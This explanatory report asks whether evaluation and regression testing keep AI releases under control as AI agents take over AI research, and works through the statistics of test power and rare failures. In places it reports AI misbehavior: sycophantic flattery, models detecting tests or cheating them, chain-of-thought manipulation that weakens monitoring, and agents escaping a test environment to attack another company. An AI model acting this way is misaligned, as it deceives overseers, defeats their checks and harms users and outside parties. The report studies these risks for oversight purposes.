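# Whether evaluation and regression testing keep releases under control when AI helps build AI

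## How AI now helps build AI, and how a release is tested

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce new AI systems. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agents now do much of this work. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. The most extreme form of this automation is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without people. Neither company reports having reached it.

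This kind of automation produces more changes to AI products, and faster. People often say the pace need not matter, because every version has to pass tests before it reaches users. A version's release gate is the set of tests and approvals it must pass. The gate should catch ordinary losses of quality, such as a chatbot that makes more mistakes or flatters its users. It should also catch dangerous behavior, such as help with building a weapon, or an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Companies check for quality and for danger in different ways, and a gate can catch one kind of problem well and the other poorly.

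### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its internal data. If anything, the figure is conservative, because it covers only lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have mentioned in public includes scripts and experimental code. Automatic code generators also produced some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than the other 20%.

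The amount of code per person has risen too. From 2021 through 2024, Anthropic's engineers merged a steady number of lines per day. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic calls this multiple "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines measure quantity over quality. When it polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks even that is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output, including work other than coding. Standard economic models all put the gain above twofold, provided that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people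 wrote before 2025. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

The caveat about lines of code matters less for testing than for productivity, because even a line that adds nothing to the product has to be reviewed and can break something. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

In September 2026 Anthropic released the share of its model research and development that Claude "leads". It was 26% in August, up from none in February, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company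 in August.

People still mostly choose what to work on, and the evidence on whether Claude could take that over is mixed. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments from real work sessions at which a colleague had taken a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The person had gone wrong at all of these moments, however. On 127 others, where the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude does far better when someone else has set the goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small training program about 52-fold without failing its correctness checks. A skilled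 person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. The ratio shows how heavily staff use agents, but it doesn't measure how much an agent achieves in an hour. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, according to an automated classifier and counting only tasks whose outcome could be established. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale, pause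 or deploy a system, as they did in July when the company paused some training after a security incident.

So people at both companies still oversee the work, but each of them now oversees much more of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have built tools that monitor the agents for them.

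### How much faster the models improve

Lines of code and agent hours measure activity. It is harder to establish whether the models themselves now improve faster, and outsiders have had little evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) added that most existing data consists of benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models, and that these may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

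METR then obtained unusually wide access to one company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

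METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. That number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval does not include. The ratio fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

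METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for more complex work.

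Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration can last. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not settle everything.

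Anthropic's public statements had been more reserved. In a document released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

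This difference matters for safety rules as well as publicity, because companies tie some of their precautions to such measurements. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

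### One change, from proposal to user

In spring 2025 OpenAI made a small change to ChatGPT's training, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's answers. The change went out with several others in an update to the model GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later described the company's review process in unusual detail, showing how such a change moves through review before release.

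A change like this begins as code, and software companies put new code through a standard set of checks. In code review, another engineer reads the change before it joins the shared codebase; at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer reads it too. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the right answer. If a function should turn a thumbs-down into a score of minus one, the unit test feeds it a thumbs-down and checks that it returns minus one. An end-to-end test runs the whole system as a user would. It sends a message, receives a reply, presses the button and checks that the vote arrives in the database. Engineers rerun these tests after every change as regression tests, which compare the new version with the old one to find anything that has become worse. These tests can establish that the code does what its author meant, but not whether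 rewarding a model for thumbs-up votes is wise.

To find that out, the company has to train a model. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The votes became one more of these signals, and the signals' relative weights shape the resulting behavior. OpenAI's teams usually test many small adjustments of this kind separately, then combine them into a single candidate for launch.

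OpenAI first runs offline evaluations. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model or product on a set of tasks or situations, and an offline one involves no live users. The offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced staff also do a "vibe check", spending significant time talking with the candidate model to notice problems that the automated tests miss.

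Safety evaluations test whether the model would help someone do harm, and how it answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also checks its most advanced models for abilities that could cause severe damage, such as carrying out cyberattacks or creating biological weapons. It hires or assigns people to attack those models and look for weaknesses, which is called red teaming. With big launches it publishes a system card, a document that reports how it tested the model and what it found.

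If the candidate still looks good, the company runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who keep the old version. OpenAI looks at votes, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use. Many software companies then use a staged rollout, widening access in steps and stopping if something goes wrong. OpenAI rolled out the April update quickly, starting on a Thursday and finishing the next day, and staff watched the results over the weekend.

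The last safeguard is rollback, which means replacing a released version with the previous one. Late on the Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. A rollback protects people from further bad answers, but not from the effects of advice they have already followed.

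### Which checks could stop a launch

In spring 2025, only some of these steps could block a release. OpenAI said its safety evaluations could, and that they focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. It used its tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. The people who decided whether to release a model could weigh offline scores, expert impressions and A/B results as they saw fit.

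The release checks were therefore strictest on misuse, where a person supplies the bad intent. They were looser on product quality and on deception by the model itself. The looser checks on deception matter more as models take over the work of building other models, because the company then relies on the models' own reports of what they did. OpenAI changed the rule after the April update, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch.

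All of this concerns public release, but staff often use a model well before then. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public ever gets it. Anthropic's employees, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders did. A check made only at public release doesn't cover this earlier use.

### Why a model is harder to test than a program

Most ordinary programs return the same output for the same input, so a programmer can often test for a single right answer. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A model that gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt once in a hundred tries will pass a single test of that prompt 99 times out of 100. A test can also fail today after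 passing yesterday, even though the model hasn't changed. Testers therefore have to run the same prompt many times and compare rates.

The effects of a change are also harder to trace in a model than in ordinary software. An engineer who edits one function can usually find the other parts of the program that call it and test those. Training adjusts many of the numbers inside a model at once, so a training signal meant to make answers more pleasant may also alter how the model handles a medical question or a request to check someone's arithmetic. Nobody can list in advance every behavior that needs a fresh test, and testing each adjustment separately does not show how the adjustments will act together.

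More fundamentally, no full specification exists for how an AI model should behave. A sorting program can be specified in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. A tester can check any result against that sentence, and an engineer can use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets its written specification on every input. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, but it is written for readers who exercise judgment, and a computer cannot determine which of two replies to prefer from a word such as "helpful" alone. Someone has to turn each principle into test cases and decide what counts as a pass. That decision may fall to an expert, a user pressing a button or another model. At Anthropic, for example, a Claude judge decides whether a coding session succeeded. In 2025, OpenAI had extensive tests for some of its principles,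 including privacy and disallowed content, and was still working on how to test others.

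## The claim that testing keeps releases under control, premise by premise

People who say that testing keeps AI releases under control can mean several things by "control", and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

### Four meanings of "controlled"

In the most ordinary sense, a release is under control if the new version is no worse than the old one at the things users rely on. The phrase can also mean that the version stays below the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, that the company can withdraw a bad version, or that people, not the AI systems doing the work, decide what ships.

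A release can be under control in one of these ways and out of control in another. People decided to launch OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, and the company was able to withdraw it, but it was still worse for users. An update can also make a model more dangerous without making it worse for users. Suppose an update makes a coding assistant better at fixing bugs and passes every regression test. The same skill may help the assistant find security holes in other people's software, and so carry it past a capability threshold.

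Control in the last two senses is weaker than it seems. A company can replace a model on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), others may have kept copies. A manager who reads only a model's summary before approving a release still makes the decision, but bases it on evidence that the model selected.

A model can also cross a threshold without being dangerous. METR thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed one even though they posed little catastrophic risk, so whether they were under control depends on whether that means staying below the threshold or posing little risk.

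### The claim at its strongest

The strongest form of the claim is that a company can make a change in any way, as long as it tests the result before shipping it. It does not matter whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, or whether anyone fully understands it. On this view, bad changes fail the tests and good ones pass, so a company that makes many more changes only has to run more tests.

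This view has considerable merit. Human programmers make mistakes too, and software companies have never relied on trusting whoever wrote the code. A test applies the same standard whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and a computer can run the test at any hour.

AI companies usually imply this claim without stating it. In February 2026, an OpenAI engineer came close to stating it in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). *Harness engineering* describes an internal software product of about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A team that began with three engineers built it in five months. The engineers did not always like the style of the code, but Lopopolo held that output which is "correct, maintainable, and legible to future agent runs" still "meets the bar".

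However, the team relied on fast repair as well as on catching faults in advance. Engineers could review a change but didn't have to, and few checks could block it from being merged. When a test failed on some runs and passed on others, the team often reran it later and let the work continue. Lopopolo wrote that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but added that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team producing less code. This reasoning suits a tool whose users are mostly colleagues, who may lose an afternoon to a fault. It doesn't apply to a model that could do harm that a later fix couldn't undo, and Lopopolo doesn't claim that it does.

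The team checked the code's structure as well as the finished product. It set strict rules for how the parts of the program could depend on each other, and automatic checks enforced them. Engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they gave that job to agents too. Lopopolo writes that the team does not yet know how coherent such a codebase will stay over years.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, has made a bolder claim about automated review. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that several copies of Claude with different personas examine each proposed change together, and a person then approves it. In a video from the same conference, Cherny says that "with this approach we catch pretty much every bug" (Fortune, *Anthropic Claude Code creator*, 2026). Lichtenberg observes that a lot depends on "pretty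 much", and Cherny gave no figure.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Cherny could still be right, because those bugs had already got past some of the company's engineers and so were probably harder than average, and the team of personas may be a better reviewer than the tool in that analysis. But a team can easily count the bugs its reviewers catch, while it learns about the others only when something goes wrong.

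### Inspecting the product instead of the process

The claim resembles an old argument about factories, that an inspector who measures every finished bolt does not need to watch the lathe. If a bolt has the right diameter and holds the right load, it makes no difference who or what cut it. This argument works when the specification covers everything that matters about a bolt, the inspector can measure all of it, and no bolt leaves the factory or does any harm before it passes inspection.

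Some AI research fits this description well. The small training program that Claude sped up, for example, still had to pass its original correctness checks. If those checks cover everything the program must do, nobody needs to know how Claude found the speedup. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, similarly reports that training a model on its own output works in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and gives worse results where it cannot.

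Factories do not rely only on inspecting the product when faults are rare and hidden. Testing a vial of injectable medicine means opening it, so the manufacturer can test only a sample of each batch. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of 20 would include a contaminated vial only about 2% of the time. Manufacturers therefore also control the process, for example by checking that the sterilizer stays hot enough for long enough. Tests of a language model are also a sample, because nobody can try every prompt.

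Testing a model also differs from inspecting a bolt in ways that weaken the comparison. A model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and the AI that helped build it may have helped build the tests too. An AI agent may already be running code on the company's computers before it has been tested.

OpenAI has moved toward inspecting the process. After its agents compromised some of its research infrastructure in July 2026, it began "requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". Aligned behavior follows what people intend. The new requirement suggests that OpenAI does not think a final inspection is enough.

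### Six premises

The strong claim is true of AI models only if six premises all hold. If any premise is false for some kind of fault, faults of that kind can reach people even though the company ran its tests.

The tests must have enough *sensitivity* to detect faults of the size that matters, at the rate that changes arrive. A test that reliably detects a ten-point fall in accuracy may miss a fall of a fifth of a point, and fifty such falls add up to ten points. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not reveal the total. Tests can also lose sensitivity as models improve. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmarks of AI research ability can saturate quickly, with models scoring so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. They say this has happened even to tasks that METR designed to avoid it.

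*Coverage* means that the tests check everything a change might break. *Harness Engineering*, AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Lopopolo, recommends starting by expanding test coverage and automating the places where people repeatedly wait or review. A team can expand coverage for a program whose functions it can list, but a model's testers have no such list, so they cannot know how much they have left out.

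The claim also depends on the premise of *validity*, that a pass still means the model is sound. A model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual (evaluation awareness), or get a test to accept work that does not do what the test was meant to check (test cheating). Companies have tried to guard against both by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out while working. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

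The premise of *independent checking* is that the checkers keep up with the makers and do not share their faults. If an agent misreads a requirement and a copy of the same agent writes the test, the test may contain the same misreading, and the faulty code will pass. In Lopopolo's project, Codex wrote the product, the tests and the software for running evaluations, and agents did almost all the reviewing. Lopopolo and Cherny rely on this premise more openly than anyone else quoted here. Cherny's use of different personas is a sensible way to try to make the reviewers disagree, but every persona is still Claude. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* warns that "self-rewarding loops", in which a model scores its own output to train itself, "hack their own judges".

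Testing before release protects people only if harm comes through a release, which is the premise of *the gate*. This is nearly true for a chatbot that flatters its users, since an unreleased version has no users to flatter. But an agent that can break into computers can do harm before it is released, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

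The last premise, *authority*, is that a bad result stops the release. OpenAI asserts this one most directly. It says that people still make such decisions, and it promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its pause in training after the July attack shows that the promise has had some effect. But a company and its critics can disagree about what the company's rules require, as OpenAI and an outside watchdog did in 2026 over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Pachocki wants the safety frameworks that the leading companies now follow voluntarily to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

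A weak premise matters more when the fault is dangerous than when it is annoying. If offline tests miss a loss of quality, an A/B test or users' complaints may still reveal it, and the company can go back to the old version. Those later checks help much less against a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, because the damage may be the first visible sign of the fault.

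### Whether safety work can keep pace

The companies' own statements about the future are much less confident than the strong claim. In the post saying that people still make the decisions, OpenAI also writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Pachocki wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet Pachocki also thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defenses. Kahn calls this circular, since OpenAI would need the stronger models to make the stronger models safe, and the company has not resolved the problem.

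Anthropic's doubts are about a future in which models build their successors without people. It thinks the rare misbehavior of today's models could then compound across generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Or models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed. Anthropic says it is possible that "we can't build, integrate, and verify the tools" needed to tell which of these is happening. If so, a company could run every test it has and still not know whether its models were becoming safer.

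Jack Clark, who co-wrote that account, said much the same about the present in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark thinks companies and eventually societies "need to figure out the tools to validate and verify" that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions. Cherny's remark about catching nearly every bug came within days of this interview. Both can be right, because Cherny was talking about bugs in code, while Clark was also talking about whether the work does what people intend. When asked about the speed of progress, Cherny was worried too and called it one of the big risks for AI.

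The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote in its *Technical primer* of November 30, 2026 that faster AI research "could outpace the ability to measure capabilities", assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. AISI also notes that progress could slow down.

Poor evaluation might itself slow AI self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go from human-level to far greater ability, suggests that self-improvement may stall partly because feedback and evaluation methods cannot grow fast enough at the required quality. But the evaluations that drive progress often don't measure safety. A company can check automatically whether code runs and use that signal to make models better programmers while its tests for deception remain poor. Programming ability would then grow quickly without adequate safety tests. Chan and colleagues note that there is little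 data on how automation affects oversight, so nobody can yet measure well the gap between ability and safety testing.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest record of what researchers expect. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people, most of them at leading AI companies or universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised adaptation lag, the study's term for the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) wrote that nearly everyone expected AI to improve faster than "we can evaluate, measure, and govern" it. Seventeen of 25 is closer to "most" than "nearly everyone", though some of the other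 eight may have agreed without bringing it up.

These numbers do not represent AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Sixteen transcripts also contain doubts about explosive growth, and one researcher at a leading company expected the change to be gradual, which would give testers more time.

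One participant, a forecasting researcher, said it is hard to write a good threshold because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A release gate needs concrete pass marks, so this difficulty affects any attempt to test for danger. Two participants thought AI systems would have little trouble producing research ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

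Twenty of them also gave a clear view on whether models that can do AI research would be released. Half expected companies to keep these models for their own use, and only four expected a public release. If companies do keep them, the models doing the most to build new AI will never have to pass a release gate.

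## How large a fault a regression test can detect

A regression test compares two estimated scores, which vary even when nothing has changed. The test can detect a real loss only if the loss stands out from this variation. Standard statistical formulas give the number of tasks needed to detect a loss of a given size.

### Why scores vary

A test contains only a sample of the tasks that users might bring, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one that an unlimited supply of tasks would give. For tasks with a pass or a fail, multiply the success rate *p* by the failure rate, divide by the number of tasks *n*, and take the square root:

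$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a coding assistant completes 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so its long-run success rate plausibly lies between 66% and 74%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how these methods apply to language models. At the time, developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. For example, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, which makes DROP about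 as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

The model's randomness adds to the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they used. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise, so a reported fall of that size may be noise too.

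Testers can reduce this randomness by running each task several times and averaging the results. But Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging doesn't reduce the randomness from the choice of tasks, which only adding more tasks can reduce.

### Detecting a fall from 70% to 67%

The chance that a test will detect a loss of a given size is its statistical power. To plan a test, a company chooses the smallest loss it wants to detect, the power it wants, and a significance level, which is how often it will accept a report of a difference when there is none. The number of tasks it needs rises with the variability of the difference between the versions, and falls with the square of the loss:

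$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

*δ* is the loss, and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single task. The two *z* values depend on the significance level and the power. At 5% significance and 80% power, the square of their sum is 7.85.

Suppose an update lowers the coding assistant's success rate from 70% to 67%. If the two versions attempt different tasks, *V* is the sum of their separate variances, about 0.431, and the company needs about 3,760 tasks per version. With 500, it would detect the drop only about 17% of the time.

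Giving both versions the same tasks makes a fall much easier to detect, because neither version can happen to get harder tasks than the other. The comparison then depends only on tasks where the outcomes differ. Suppose 15% of tasks change outcome, with 9% going from success to failure and 6% going the other way. *V* is then about 0.149, and about 1,300 tasks are enough. With 500, the company would detect the fall about 41% of the time.

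Smaller losses need far more tasks. With the same invented inputs, the numbers are:

| Fall from 70% | Tasks per version, separate sets | Tasks, shared set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 110 |
| 3 points | 3,760 | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 33,300 | 11,800 |
| 0.2 points | 826,000 | 294,000 |

Many real tests are smaller than this. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference would take 969 questions under somewhat more favorable assumptions, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new evaluation. Wang notes that leading tests of agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that one, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100. Better analysis can partly compensate for a small test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically have to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats the models as having taken separate tests. Comparing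 the models problem by problem and averaging scores over repeated answers reduces this to between two and four points.

A company can catch a series of tiny losses without running 294,000 tasks if it also compares each version with a fixed older one. Fifteen losses of 0.2 points add up to three points, which a test on 1,300 shared tasks would usually detect. But by then engineers have to search fifteen changes for the cause, and improvements made in the meantime may have hidden the losses.

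*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression test built at Amazon on the shared-task principle. The test uses a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every task on which the two versions did equally well and counts the gains and losses on the rest. If the new version is no worse, a changed outcome is as likely to be a gain as a loss. More losses than chance would explain point to a real decline.

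The Amazon team tried this on compressed models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. With about 20,000 questions, the team flagged a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B whose accuracy had fallen by just 0.29 points. By the formula above, the team's main test would detect a true loss of this size only about 65% of the time.

Counting changed outcomes would not have shown whether a model had lost accuracy. Rerunning an unmodified model, or moving it to different hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of outcomes with no real loss of accuracy. One compressed model changed 8.7% of outcomes and still scored as well as the original, though anyone who relied on the tasks it now failed would have been worse off.

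### What a pass rules out

A test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses a stricter rule for methods that make models run faster. Its researchers decided in advance that the smallest loss that mattered was 0.3 points on their rating scale. They called a faster version equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.3 points of zero. As a check, they tested two versions they already knew to be worse. Their method detected both losses, but measured them as about twice as large as the researchers had predicted from earlier measurements made under different conditions.

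Few small tests could meet such a rule. In the coding assistant example, with 500 shared tasks and 15% of outcomes changing, the 90% interval would extend 2.8 points each way even if the two versions tied, so the company could not rule out a loss of two points. Under the usual rule, which blocks a release only when a loss is statistically significant, a team can make a bad version more likely to pass by testing it less. The stricter rule removes that incentive because a smaller test makes equivalence harder to show.

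### Behavior too rare to appear in a test

Dangerous behavior is often rare, so testers may never see it. If a failure doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

A model that completes 10,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the product 100 million times a day, an invented but plausible figure, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To show that failures happen less than once a day, the company would need 300 million runs without a failure, all of them resembling real use.

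OpenAI's own audits have a similar limit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from after GPT-5.4's release for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, so they could expect to find only behavior that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At 100 million uses a day, a problem just below that rate would occur nearly 2,900 times a day. They also say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

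Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare failures before they occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and extended the trend in the highest probabilities to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method relies on the ten riskiest questions in the sample, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

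Another approach, importance sampling, uses an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. Researchers count the copy's failures and correct for how much more likely the alteration made them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary testing would usually have found nothing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

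Yang and colleagues worked with models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also had to define each event before they could search for it, so these methods offer less help with failures nobody has thought of. They could still make tests for known dangers, such as deleting a customer's database, much more sensitive.

### False alarms

A company that tracks many measures will get some false alarms. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a loss after a harmless change. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so each harmless change has about a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

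If the company tests 100 changes a week and two of them are harmful, the tests will flag about 63 of the 98 harmless changes. Around 97% of the flagged changes will then be harmless. Engineers who have investigated a few dozen of them have good reason to start ignoring the flags.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence on each measure. Cutting the false-alarm rate for each measure from 5% to 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. But the company then needs more than twice as many tasks to detect the same loss with the same power.

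People who publish model rankings often skip this correction. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalyzed one ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis both matched the models question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons. When a team picks the best-scoring of many candidate versions, the same kind of luck inflates that version's score.

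Real measures are rarely independent, so the 64% is only a rough guide. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) studied flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably even when the code hasn't changed, in ordinary software. Three quarters of them failed in clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each. If an AI company's measures fail together, false alarms will be less frequent, but each will look more like a serious regression.

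According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), software teams commonly deal with a failed test by running it again and accepting the change if it passes once. This is reasonable when the failure was random, but *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites earlier work in which real faults caused failures about as often as flaky tests did.

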